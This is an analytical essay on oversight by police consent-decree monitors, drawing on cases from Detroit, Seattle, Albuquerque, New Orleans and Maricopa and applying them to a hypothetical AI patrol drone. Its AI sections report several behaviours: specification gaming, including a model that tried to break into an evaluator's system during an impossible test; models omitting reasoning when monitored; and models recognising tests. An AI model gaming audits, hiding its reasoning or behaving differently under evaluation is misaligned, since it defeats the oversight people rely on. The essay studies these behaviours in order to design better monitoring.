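A monitor can estimate how much force goes unreported by using a record that officers did not write. Suppose reviewers watch a random sample of body-camera video and find 40 uses of force, and the department has reports on 28 of them, or 70%. If the department received 700 reports that year, and about 70% of all uses of force were reported, officers used force about 1,000 times (700 ÷ 0.7).

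Ecologists count fish in a similar way. They mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

With only 40 incidents, the estimate is rough. The 95% interval runs from about 850 to 1,280 uses of force. If reviewers found 400 incidents and 280 had reports, the interval would narrow to about 940 to 1,070.

The monitor should make the same check every year. An incomplete count can still show a trend correctly, as long as the share of incidents that goes unreported stays the same. In the example at the start of this section, reports fell from 1,000 to 700. If officers reported every incident in the first year and 70% in the second, they used force equally often in both. But if they reported 70% in both years, force fell by 30%, from about 1,430 incidents to 1,000.

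The method also assumes that the two sources miss incidents for unrelated reasons, but officers who don't report force may also leave their cameras off. If there were another 200 uses of force with neither a report nor a video, the monitor would still estimate 1,000 when the true number was 1,200.

Hospital records can fill part of this gap, because a hospital treats a broken arm whether or not a camera was running. If local hospitals treated 60 people injured by police and the department had reports on only 45 of them, a quarter of those injuries would be missing from the police figures. If police reports of injuries fall over several years while the hospitals' count stays level, officers are probably reporting fewer of the injuries they cause. If both fall, the improvement is more likely to be real.

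Hospital records are an incomplete check on police reports of force. Some injured people never seek treatment, others don't tell the staff who hurt them, and low-level force often leaves no injury. To match a patient to a police report, the monitor needs at least a date, a place and a description, but hospitals have to protect their patients' privacy.

Video review is more complete but takes a lot of work. The 2022 study in New York needed 12 retired judges and 19 graduate students. Software can help. One algorithm grouped more than 650,000 recordings of low-level encounters into the roughly 200,000 incidents they appeared to show. In *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, Voigt and Camp (2026) used language-processing software on body-camera footage. According to the monitor's summary, officers often asked for consent to a search in ambiguous phrases such as "can I check". Similar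 software could flag likely unreported stops for people to review.

### Gaming by AI systems and their vendors

Figures about an AI system can mislead in the same ways, and the operator may not realise it. Suppose the patrol drone's vendor counts an "alert" whenever the software is at least 60% confident that it has seen an offence. The vendor then raises the threshold to 70% in a monthly update, and 300 of every 1,000 alerts become "observations". If the drone still follows people after an observation, alerts fall by 30% but it follows just as many people home.

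This kind of relabelling already happens, as with the Department of Homeland Security's visa database and plate reader. As with police use of force, the city should set its definitions in advance and recalculate old figures when those definitions change. It should also count what happens to people, such as encounters, because the vendor's choice of threshold doesn't change whether an encounter took place.

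The drone might also write the report on each encounter. If its software mistook a phone for a knife, the report would describe a knife, and an officer who arrived later might sign it without knowing it was wrong. The report isn't independent evidence, because it repeats the software's mistake. Reviewers should judge a random sample of encounters from the raw video before they read the drone's reports, and the city should store that video where the vendor can't alter it.

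Some AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this too. The reasoning is useful evidence, but the system is again writing its own record. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that several of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening. In the technical paper behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at leaving things out of it when told to. OpenAI has found that its AI agents write noticeably less when they know a monitor is watching, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

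Other organisations' records are a better check on the drones' log. If the city's emergency dispatchers recorded 5,000 requests for officers from the drones and the log contained only 4,500, a tenth of the requests would be missing, whether through a fault or deliberate omission. Hospital records would still help identify injuries that officers caused after a drone summoned them, but not cases where a drone wrongly followed someone who was never hurt.

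A vendor can also tune a system to the figure the court audits. If the monitor counts every time a drone follows someone for more than ten minutes, the vendor might train the software to avoid those cases. The software could learn to hand over to a second drone after nine minutes, and the drones would still follow the person for just as long. Nobody would have to plan the handovers, because training rewards whatever lowers the count.

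AI researchers call this specification gaming, the subject of *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). AISI found an extreme case when it gave a model a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a set-up error. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation system, and set off a security alert.

If the drone's monitor had to share its audit methods 90 days in advance, as in New Orleans, the vendor could use updates in the meantime to prepare the software for the audit. The city should publish the rules the drone must follow, but the monitor should keep its specific checks secret until it has drawn the sample. The monitor should also keep the encounters it has judged out of the vendor's training data, at least until it has finished testing new versions on them.

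### AI models that suspect a test

Police officers often behave differently when they know someone is watching, and some AI models can tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a set of tests that measures this ability, warns that detection can distort results in either direction. A model might behave well because it suspects a test, or badly because it has worked out that its actions will have no real consequences.

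In some tests, models often consider whether they are being evaluated. 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one AISI test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an earlier case in which Anthropic looked inside a model for signs of test recognition. Anthropic found them in about 26% of the problems in a standard coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. If test recognition improves a model's behaviour, its test results will look better than its behaviour with real users.

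Researchers disagree about how much test awareness changes a model's behaviour. One study cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found that models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that when Anthropic suppressed signs of test awareness in one of its models, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of a test but says little about how this affects the model's behaviour.

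The most relevant evidence for patrol drones comes from *SayDo* (2026), which tested AI models controlling robots in simulation. On hazardous tasks, one model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Two other models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. The dangers may have been more obvious in those episodes, however, and the paper found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model noted that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but it decided that the test probably called for doing the task, and went ahead.

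A drone that uses a general-purpose AI model to decide what to do might recognise that it is being tested, which a simple program that detects people in video can't do. The monitor should therefore test such a drone mainly on real encounters, chosen at random after they have happened. The drone can't recognise the test while it is following someone, because the monitor hasn't yet picked the encounter. Reviews of body-camera video work the same way.

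Real encounters won't cover rare situations such as a riot, so the city will still need staged tests. The monitor can check how far to trust these tests by also staging ordinary scenes and comparing the drone's behaviour in them with its behaviour in similar real encounters. If the drone follows the wrong person in 1% of the staged scenes and 3% of the real encounters, the monitor shouldn't rely on its results in a staged riot.

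## Whether the monitor can be trusted

A monitor can catch a department gaming its figures only if the monitor is honest and good at the job. Critics often use "capture" for everything that goes wrong with monitors, even though these are several different faults. Monitor capture means that a monitor's judgement is biased towards the interests of the body it oversees, or towards its own interest in continued work. A monitor who wants to please the police will pass reforms that officers don't follow, while one who wants more work will fail reforms that officers are following.

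Monitors can also be too close to the department's leaders and come to see events the way those leaders do, without anyone asking for a favour. Some monitors make mistakes, which may help or hurt the department.

### Detroit's monitor and the mayor

In July 2003 Judge Julian Cook appointed the lawyer Sheryl Robinson Wood to monitor Detroit's police under two consent decrees. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals says in *In re Sheryl L. Robinson Wood* (2011) that she had undisclosed personal communications with the city's mayor, Kwame Kilpatrick, from late 2003 through 2004, and "intimate contact" with him early in 2004. She resigned in July 2009, after the FBI found text messages between them and the judge confronted her. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *United States of America v. City of Detroit*, the judge found that she had also had "inappropriate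 discussions" with Kilpatrick about the lawsuit.

It isn't clear that any of this changed her findings. The appeals court, which publicly censured her, accepted that her conduct had not harmed the monitored cases. It also noted that Judge Cook had not asked her to resign and believed she could continue. But the censure came from a negotiated settlement of the disciplinary case, without a fresh review of her reports.

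The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *U.S. v. City of Detroit, Michigan* records that the judge extended one of the decrees in 2004 and both in 2007, during the monitor's tenure. A monitor helping the mayor escape supervision would probably not have wanted those extensions. She could still have been lenient on particular requirements, and nobody could have ruled that out without judging the original cases again.

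The city asked Judge Cook to make the former monitor and the three firms she had worked for return everything it had paid for monitoring, $10,049,493. He refused in December 2010. He doubted that he had the power, because neither she nor the firms were parties to the case, and he found no useful precedent involving a monitor. He also worried that the dispute would distract everyone from reforming the police. He said the city could sue separately, and it did. In 2011 the city council accepted $350,000 from two of the firms (*Ex-Detroit police monitor disciplined over 'intimate contact' with Kilpatrick*, 2011), about 3.5% of what the city had paid.

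Detroit also had no monitor for ten weeks while the court replaced the previous one. WKAR's *Judge will size up new Detroit police monitor* (2009) reported that the city and the Justice Department had again agreed on a candidate, so the city still helped choose who would assess it.

### Fees and the incentive to continue

Detroit's payments averaged about $1.7 million a year, and Robinson Wood charged $525 an hour, according to CBS News' *City Objects To $100K In Bills By Ex-Cop Monitor* (2010). *Who Monitors the Consent Decree Monitors* (2021), an editorial in Police Magazine, a trade magazine for officers, complains that monitors make as much as $2 million a year. It quotes Anne Kirkpatrick, a former Oakland police chief, who asked of her monitor's million-dollar contract, "Where is the incentive to find you in compliance?"

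Kirkpatrick had led a department that the monitor was grading, but her question is a good one. The Justice Department accepted in 2021 that a monitor's duty to a city can conflict with the monitor's own "bottom line".

An incentive to prolong the work doesn't prove that a monitor did so. In Albuquerque, James Ginger said at first that the monitor's job would take four years and cost $4.5 million, according to Searchlight New Mexico. By May 2024 it had lasted nearly ten years and the city had paid him more than $12 million. He had planned on about $1.1 million a year and received perhaps $1.3 million, so most of the overrun came from the extra years. A monitor prolonging the work could explain those years, but so could the police department's slowness in investigating its officers' use of force.

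Ginger also reported full compliance in the end, although doing so was against his financial interest. The city had cut his pay by about 30% the year before, on the grounds that more compliance meant less work for him. Police Magazine gives examples of long and expensive decrees, but no example of a monitor failing a department on a requirement the department had met.

Critics also object to the same people monitoring several cities. The pool is small, and the candidates for Seattle's post in 2020 included Natashia Tidwell, who has also been the monitor for Ferguson, Missouri. Someone who monitors several cities may be too busy to do any of them well. Cities usually help to choose their monitors, so a monitor who hopes to be hired elsewhere also has a reason to seem easy to work with. This can bias the monitor's judgement in favour of the police, whereas the hope of extending the current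 contract can bias it against them.

Police Magazine suggests replacing monitors with salaried Justice Department lawyers, who would have no incentive to run up fees. But monitoring would then depend on whoever runs the department, which has lost most of its lawyers for these cases since 2024. Court-appointed monitors can keep working despite those losses.

### Seattle's friendly texts

Judge James Robart appointed Antonio Oftelie, a Harvard scholar and business consultant, as Seattle's monitor in September 2020. Robart did so "following discussions with the Parties", according to the *Order Appointing Monitor* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2020).

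The police already knew Oftelie well. For *Derailing the Defund*, Stellmacher (2023) obtained emails from that year through public records requests. They indicate that the department's chief strategy officer wrote a first draft of an opinion article that Oftelie then published under his own name on the news site Crosscut. Two days after the article appeared, the department's head of legal affairs, Rebecca Boatright, recommended him to the mayor as the next monitor. Oftelie also signed a court declaration that praised the department. Boatright appears to have written it, though nobody seems to have filed it.

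Crosscut withdrew the article in 2023. Its executive editor explained that Oftelie had not told the site he was working closely with the police on the article (Lee, 2023, *What Crosscut learned from a public records request by Real Change*). Oftelie denied that any police or city official had ever written for him, which is hard to reconcile with the emails. He also said that a monitor should be in constant contact with the city's executives. That is fair, since monitors can't understand a department's problems or advise it without talking to the people who run it.

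The Seattle newspaper The Stranger later published some of Oftelie's text messages. In March 2023 he sent two senior police officials and a former one a news story about a detective's claim of racial and gender discrimination, commented "Sigh", and asked about her motives. One of them replied that the detective was ready to retire and wanted to be paid on the way out. About a week later, Oftelie backed a finding that the department had complied with the decree.

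The detective's reaction doesn't show that the compliance finding was wrong, because his claim was about how the department treated its own staff and the decree was mainly about how it treated the public. An exchange from 2021 is more worrying. The police chief had decided not to discipline a lieutenant who ordered tear gas and blast balls against a largely peaceful crowd in 2020. Oftelie told Boatright that there had been no warning to disperse and that the order was a "knee-jerk reaction". Oftelie still agreed with the chief, and said that he wanted the department to learn from the incident, whereas residents wanted officers held accountable.

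Oftelie expressed this view privately to the department's lawyer, and it concerned a kind of decision he was supposed to assess. The texts are good evidence that he was too close to the department, even though someone independent could hold the same view. The article and the recommendation are a stronger reason to suspect capture, because the police had apparently helped write his public praise of them before they lobbied for him as monitor. None of this settles whether Seattle had complied, which depends on what its officers were doing.

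### Albuquerque's 77 shootings

Ginger's table lists 77 police shootings in 2018, when there were ten. The error looks like incompetence. He had copied the 77 from an earlier report, where it was also wrong, since the figures for the three years add up to only 29. Searchlight New Mexico found dozens of errors in his reports, including the wrong year on a cover sheet.

A monitor captured by the police would be unlikely to overstate their shootings by 67. A monitor who wanted to prolong the work might, but carelessness is a much simpler explanation for a copied table. The error doesn't justify dismissing everything Ginger did. He repeatedly criticised supervisors and commanders for excusing serious violations, and was apparently better at judging individual cases than at checking a table.

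His errors survived because few people can have read the reports closely. They run to nearly 6,000 pages, and a reporter needed three weeks to go through them. The city said it had regularly sent letters about misrepresentations it found but had no formal control over the reports. It shouldn't have that control, because a city that could correct its monitor's arithmetic might start changing the conclusions too, so someone else has to check the figures.

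### The 2021 reforms

In 2021 the U.S. Department of Justice interviewed supporters and critics of monitors and adopted 19 changes, which it set out in its *Review of the Use of Monitors in Civil Settlement Agreements*. The changes most relevant to a monitor's independence and competence are below.

| Change | Fault it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cap on fees | Interest in continued work | Limits the cost of each year but not the number of years |
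| Fixed terms, which a judge can renew after a review | Interest in continued work, incompetence | A monitor who wants another term has to please the people the judge consults |
| No lead monitor on more than one team at a time | Overwork, and the appearance of an industry | The next contract can still affect a monitor's judgement |
| Common assessment methods | Incompetence, inconsistent grading | A monitor can still enter false figures or misjudge a case |
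| Public bills, plans and methods | Interest in continued work, incompetence | Somebody has to read them |
| Public questioning of finalists for the post | Capture, closeness | Residents can't ask about ties they don't know of |

The fee cap could bias the monitor's findings. The Justice Department suggested tying the cap to the city's progress and letting judges raise or lower it according to the effort made and the compliance achieved. If the monitor's pay falls as compliance rises, as it did in Albuquerque, the monitor loses money with every favourable finding. If pay rises with compliance, the monitor has a reason to pass the police department too early. A flat fee, which the Justice Department also proposed exploring, avoids both problems, but the monitor would earn the same for doing less work.

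None of the changes would have done much to stop a monitor from growing close to officials during the job. Robinson Wood could have accepted a cap, a fixed term and a ban on other posts, and still have met the mayor in secret.

Nobody knows yet whether the changes work. They applied only to future decrees, and few new federal decrees took effect before 2025, when the Justice Department withdrew from decrees that judges had not yet approved. The common methods are the easiest of the changes to use without a new decree. Barge and colleagues have since written their guide for monitors, but comparing monitors who follow it with those who don't would take years.

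### What judges and publication can catch

Defenders of monitors usually argue that monitors only advise. Joel Merkel, a co-chair of Seattle's Community Police Commission, told The Stranger that Judge Robart has the final say on compliance and that the court publishes all the monitor's reports. The commission also gives the court its own views.

Judges do sometimes refuse to go along with a city. In December 2013, Detroit asked Judge Cook to suspend monitoring of 86 paragraphs that it had complied with for at least two years. He refused the following month and reminded the city that it had to prove its compliance (*USA v. Det City, et al*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan). In Seattle, the city and the Justice Department predicted that the police would comply with the rules on crowd control and officer accountability by the end of 2023. Judge Robart replied, "Record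 me as extremely skeptical" (*Judge overseeing Seattle police reform raises questions over racial disparities*, The Columbian).

In September 2023 the federal judge found that the Seattle police had remained in compliance with much of the decree, but he kept two subjects under supervision, as the Seattle City Council's *Seattle Councilmember Herbold's statement on federal court's Consent Decree ruling* (2023) describes. The city and the Justice Department had themselves proposed leaving those two subjects with the court, so the ruling is weaker evidence of an independent check than it seems. The judge questioned their timetable but largely accepted their proposal for which parts of the decree to keep under supervision.

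A judge also sees the department mostly through the monitor's reports, and can't tell from them what the monitor has left out. In Detroit, the FBI found the texts more than five years after the secret contact began. Reporters discovered the problems in Seattle and Albuquerque. Publication helped in Albuquerque because anyone could compare Ginger's table with the police department's own count. The reports alone would not have been enough in Seattle, where a reporter needed the public records law to get the emails.

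### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to admit outside evaluators, whose job is somewhat like a monitor's. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators examine the companies' AI models and safety practices rather than police equipment, but a patrol drone vendor could offer a city a similar arrangement.

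The company chooses the evaluators, but they may be more financially independent than a police monitor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially, and METR raises donations. However, Anthropic supplies the METR team's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on cooling-off periods and disclosing conflicts of interest.

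AI companies have much more power over what the public reads than New Orleans had under its consent decree. The city could comment on its monitor's draft reports, but the decree gave it no right to delete anything. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

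METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, so readers at least know that evidence is missing. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, had reported no such problem in the spring. It stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where it said so. Closer access may make the problem worse, because evaluators see more of what a company wants to keep secret.

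OpenAI has also somewhat loosened its control over what assessors publish. In June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post about an OpenAI model that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Under the November agreements, assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

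The companies can also decide whether these evaluators stay, because no judge appointed them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. An assessor who wants to be invited back has much the same reason to be agreeable as a monitor who wants a contract with another city.

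OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge, but considers the four assessors credible and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. A city that broke a similar promise in a consent decree would have to explain the breach to a judge.

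Close ties between evaluators and AI companies are also a risk. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. METR deserves credit for disclosing its ties, which neither Robinson Wood nor Oftelie did. Stricter rules on friendships could leave a company with less competent evaluators, because few people understand these models well enough to test them and many of those people know each other. Outsiders would also have trouble checking evaluators' messages to staff at a private company, because a reporter couldn't obtain them through public records laws, as one did in Seattle.

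### Choosing, paying and checking the drone's monitor

The patrol drone's monitor could come to serve the interests of the police who operate the fleet or the vendor that built it. A judge should choose the monitor through an open competition. The police and the vendor could object to a candidate, with reasons, but they shouldn't nominate one. If the city is not under a court order, the council or an elected auditor should choose the monitor, so that the police chief doesn't hire the person who will assess the chief's programme.

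Each applicant should list, under oath, any work, payments or joint writing with the city, the police or the vendor over the past five years. Judge Robart would have learned about the Crosscut article from an honest list. A list wouldn't have helped in Detroit, where the secret contact began after the appointment, so the monitor should have to keep it up to date. The monitor should also discuss the case with the police and the vendor only through channels that the court archives, and the court should release those messages after each report unless it has a specific reason not to.

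The city and the vendor should pay the monitor a fixed annual fee through the court. Detroit used a similar arrangement. Robinson Wood applied to the judge for her fees, the city sent payments to the court's clerk, and in 2003 the judge fined the city $8,000 after it failed to follow his payment order. Paying through the court stops a city from withholding pay from a monitor it dislikes, though it didn't prevent a secret relationship in Detroit. Limiting the monitor to a single four-year term would remove the temptation to please whoever decides on reappointment, but it would also mean losing an experienced monitor.

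The monitor's fee needn't be enormous. Human review of the drone's encounters would take about 2,200 hours a year, which would cost $1.16 million at Robinson Wood's rate of $525 an hour. But most of the work is watching video and filling in a structured form, and trained reviewers at $100 an hour could do it for $220,000. The monitor would need more money for statistics, software and difficult cases, but the court shouldn't pay a senior lawyer's rate for all of the work.

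A second team, perhaps from a university, should check the monitor's work. The court should choose and pay this team separately. Each year the team could rejudge a random 300 of the roughly 6,500 encounters that the monitor's reviewers had judged, without seeing their verdicts. It should also recalculate every published table from the original data, which would have caught Albuquerque's 77 shootings.

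The pattern of disagreements would help show what was wrong with the monitor. At the error rates assumed earlier, about 45 of the 300 encounters would be wrongful and 255 proper. A careless monitor who got one in ten wrong would clear four or five of the wrongful encounters and condemn about 25 of the proper ones. One who favoured the police or the vendor might clear 20 of the wrongful encounters and condemn almost none of the proper ones. A monitor trying to prolong the job would condemn many proper encounters and clear almost no wrongful ones.

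The check couldn't distinguish capture from closeness, since either would make the monitor lenient. The court would need the archived messages to tell them apart, but it could replace a lenient monitor without knowing why it was lenient. The second team will also make mistakes, so the judge should watch the disputed videos before dismissing anyone.

The order appointing the monitor should spell out the duty to disclose contacts, and require the monitor and any firm involved to repay fees if the monitor breaks that duty. They should sign that term before starting work, so that the city doesn't have to bring a separate lawsuit to get its money back, as Detroit did, recovering only a small fraction.

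## What a monitor may see and what a court can compel

Even an honest, competent monitor can miss misconduct that happens outside the records they check. Their access depends on the terms of the court order and on who holds the evidence. The monitor also can't make a department fix the problems they find. Only a judge can compel a change, and that often takes years.

### What a decree opens

Federal decrees generally give the monitor access to a police department's staff, buildings, meetings and records, except for confidential legal advice. The New Orleans monitors went to the scenes of police shootings, attended hearings on serious uses of force and watched body-camera video. In July 2023 they checked interrogation and line-up records in the police districts without warning, according to the Office of the Consent Decree Monitor's *Report of the Consent Decree Monitor* (2023). A surprise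 check gives a department no time to prepare, unlike a formal audit with 90 days' notice.

According to the Office of the Consent Decree Monitor's *Annual Report of the Consent Decree Monitor* (2025), the monitor could audit whether the city was meeting the decree's material requirements, but had only the authority the decree gave it. The district attorney, who was not a party to the decree, also held some of the evidence. The police told the monitor that in June 2024 the district attorney had stopped giving them detailed reasons for refusing to prosecute people they had arrested. Those reasons can reveal unlawful searches. The monitor asked the police for whatever they had received.

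Vendors caused similar trouble. The vendor of the department's early-warning software, which is supposed to help supervisors spot officers with repeated complaints or uses of force, had left several faults unfixed for years despite repeated requests, according to the Office of the Consent Decree Monitor's *Report of the Consent Decree Monitor* (2025). The monitor could mark the city down for missing data, but could only recommend that the police press the company for repairs.

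Some evidence was never recorded. Four of the 35 Taser incidents that the department audited for 2022 and early 2023 had no body-camera footage, mainly because detectives and officers working off-duty jobs didn't have cameras.

### Live facial recognition in New Orleans

A 2022 city ordinance let the New Orleans police use facial recognition only to look for specific suspects in violent crimes. For each search, officers had to send a still image to a state centre in Baton Rouge, where two trained examiners had to agree on any match. The police also had to report their searches to the city council. The monitor spent significant time on the department's policy before approving it and promised to audit how officers used the technology (Office of the Consent Decree Monitor, 2023).

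At about the same time, officers also began to receive matches from Project NOLA, a private group run by the former police officer Bryan Lagarde. Its network of more than 200 cameras scanned the faces of passers-by for people on a watch list. When the software found a match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) reported that the network played a role in dozens of arrests, including those of at least four people charged only with nonviolent crimes. The city had no contract with Project NOLA and paid it nothing.

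The monitor carried out the promised audit in December 2023. Officers had made only 19 official requests that year, and one had produced a match that helped investigators. The Office of the Consent Decree Monitor (2024) found that staff had made good-faith efforts to follow the policy, and inferred that they were not using facial recognition heavily. By then, Project NOLA had been sending live alerts for most of the year. The audit started from the official request forms, which nobody had to fill in to receive an alert.

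Several investigators told the audit they were reluctant to make more requests because the official process was slow and seldom found anyone. Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023) had already reported the process's poor results that summer. The monitor might have taken this reluctance as a reason to ask what investigators were using instead.

Nothing in the monitor's account of the audit suggests that the team knew about the alerts. Police paperwork would seldom have revealed them, because officers left facial recognition out of their reports in most of the arrests for which the Post obtained detailed records. The department's reports to the council included none of these cases. But Project NOLA posted about its matches on Facebook, where it claimed at least 34 arrests, and Lagarde told Michigan Public (2025) that he had been open about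 the technology from the start.

A random sample of arrests could easily have missed the alerts too, because so few arrests involved them. The monitor would have done better to ask officers which apps they used and to search the department's email for the names of private camera networks.

The monitor probably had the authority to do this. The decree covered stops, searches and arrests, and the monitor had approved the facial recognition policy and audited compliance with it. The police later confirmed that some officers had installed Project NOLA's viewing app on police workstations, which the monitor could have inspected. Project NOLA's own records would have been harder to obtain, because it was a private group outside the decree and it deleted its video after 30 days.

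The district attorney, Jason Williams, argued that officers were only receiving tips, as they might from a resident looking out of her window. That fairly describes an unprompted call, but officers also asked Project NOLA for help. In one case a detective sent Lagarde pictures of a man who had snatched a phone. Project NOLA used facial recognition to suggest a name, the police obtained a warrant, and Lagarde put the man on the watch list. A few days later the cameras detected him and sent an alert to the police, who arrested him. The police report credited Lagarde with helping to identify the man but did not mention facial recognition. A police sergeant said the detective had asked only for video.

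Anne Kirkpatrick, the former Oakland chief who had questioned her monitor's incentives there, was by then running the New Orleans police. She paused the alerts in April 2025, after a captain flagged them in a review and about two months after the Post began asking for records. The monitor's annual report came out two weeks later. It lists a drone policy among those the team reviewed in 2024, but has no section on facial recognition. The report on the first quarter of 2025 lists no audit of facial recognition either.

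The city had entered its sustainment period that January, and the monitor's audits were now mostly limited checks of audits the department had done itself, so a practice the department had not audited was especially easy to miss. The judge still had full authority and could suspend the sustainment period at any time, as the Office of the Consent Decree Monitor (2024) had explained to residents.

In November 2025, the *Final Report of the Consent Decree Monitor* recommended that the police adopt policies on AI, facial recognition and drones, and train officers on them, "well before deployment". That is sensible, but it would not have prevented this problem, because New Orleans already had an ordinance and an approved policy when the live alerts began. The city had no way to discover tools that officers were using outside the policy.

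The pause also left a large gap, because alerts still went to Project NOLA's staff, who passed people's locations to the police by phone, text and email. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, cites emails showing that officers were still sending photographs to Lagarde in November 2025, the month the judge ended the decree. The department dismissed a complaint about such requests on the grounds that they were not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposes the programme, but the emails came from the department's own files. An order covering this kind of technology should define "use" to include asking someone else to run it.

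### From an adverse report to contempt

A monitor's adverse report doesn't compel anyone to act. The parties usually negotiate first. If that fails, one of them can ask the judge to enforce the decree, and the judge may issue a supplemental order with more specific duties. The judge can hold a party that disobeys in contempt and, as a last resort, transfer some of the officials' powers to an outsider.

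In 2023, for the first time, the New Orleans police withheld documents from the monitor and the Justice Department, and the city banned officers from attending important court hearings. Judge Morgan ordered the department to show cause, meaning to explain why she should not find it in violation of the decree. After a hearing, she found that the city and the police were not complying. Kirkpatrick, the new police chief, submitted a plan to correct the violations, and the judge deferred a decision on sanctions. Cooperation soon improved. The threat of sanctions and the change of chief probably both helped.

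Sheriff Joe Arpaio of Maricopa County, Arizona, resisted for much longer. In *Melendres v. Arpaio*, a class action on behalf of Latino drivers and passengers, Judge G. Murray Snow ordered the sheriff's office in December 2011 to stop detaining people solely because deputies believed they were in the country unlawfully. Deputies continued these detentions for about 17 months. After a trial, Snow found in 2013 that the office had racially profiled Latinos, ordered reforms and later appointed Robert Warshaw as monitor. In 2014 Snow told the office to collect deputies' video recordings quietly, so that nobody could destroy them first, but commanders announced the collection by email.

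In May 2016 Judge Snow held Arpaio and three aides in civil contempt, which is meant to make people obey an order or compensate those they have harmed. He ordered compensation for people deputies had wrongly detained, and put someone independent in charge of misconduct cases the office had mishandled. Criminal contempt is a punishment for defying the court. Another judge convicted Arpaio of it in July 2017, but President Trump pardoned him the next month, before sentencing. The pardon left the civil orders in force. By then Arpaio was already out of office, because voters had replaced him in November 2016.

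Contempt is less suited to cases where an agency lacks the capacity to comply. In 2022 Judge Snow held Arpaio's successor, Paul Penzone, in civil contempt over a backlog of about 2,000 misconduct investigations. Penzone had been far more cooperative than Arpaio, but his office still had too few investigators. The judge therefore set staffing requirements and gave the monitor more authority over the backlog.

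Judge Snow's first contempt finding came almost four and a half years after the order the sheriff disobeyed. In that time the patrol drone would have about 440,000 encounters. At the 1% error rate used earlier, it would wrong 4,400 people before the city faced a penalty.

The wording of an order also matters, because a judge generally needs clear and convincing evidence that a party broke a specific and definite command before holding it in contempt. An order that a drone "must not follow anyone over a private garden" would be much easier to enforce this way than one that it "must treat people reasonably", which would be hard to enforce.

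### Oakland's compliance director

In 2012, nearly ten years after Oakland's settlement, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked Judge Thelton Henderson to put the police department under a receiver, an outsider who takes over officials' powers. The threat was credible because Henderson had already put California's prison health care under a receiver. The city and the plaintiffs agreed on a compliance director instead. The director could order changes to policies, discipline and equipment, including software, and could remove the police chief with the judge's approval. The city could ask the judge to review the director's decisions.

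Thomas Frazier, a former Baltimore police commissioner, took the job in March 2013. Less than a year later, Judge Henderson dismissed him and gave his powers to Warshaw, who had been Oakland's monitor since 2010. The judge had concluded that the two posts duplicated each other and cost more than he had expected.

Because Warshaw held both posts, he could order a change and then report on whether it had worked. If he chose a bad policy, he would have to criticise himself, and if he declared the reforms complete, he would lose both jobs. In 2018 Oakland officers shot and killed Joshua Pawlik, a homeless man whom they had found unconscious with a gun in his hand. Kirkpatrick, who led the department under this arrangement, concluded that the shooting was within policy, and Warshaw overruled her. He may well have been right, but he also assessed whether the department's discipline was sound.

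The judge's concern about cost was reasonable, but the court could have appointed someone to audit only the compliance director's own decisions, for much less than a second full team.

Even with Warshaw's combined powers, the court didn't hear about serious misconduct promptly. In September 2015, an Oakland officer left a suicide note that led to allegations that several officers had sexually exploited a teenager. The department's investigation stalled, and the judge didn't step in until March 2016.

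Private plaintiffs started the cases that produced the strongest measures in Maricopa and Oakland, so enforcement there didn't depend on the Justice Department. A judge can order a city to explain itself without waiting for a request, but residents can't count on a judge to do so.

### Union contracts and arbitration

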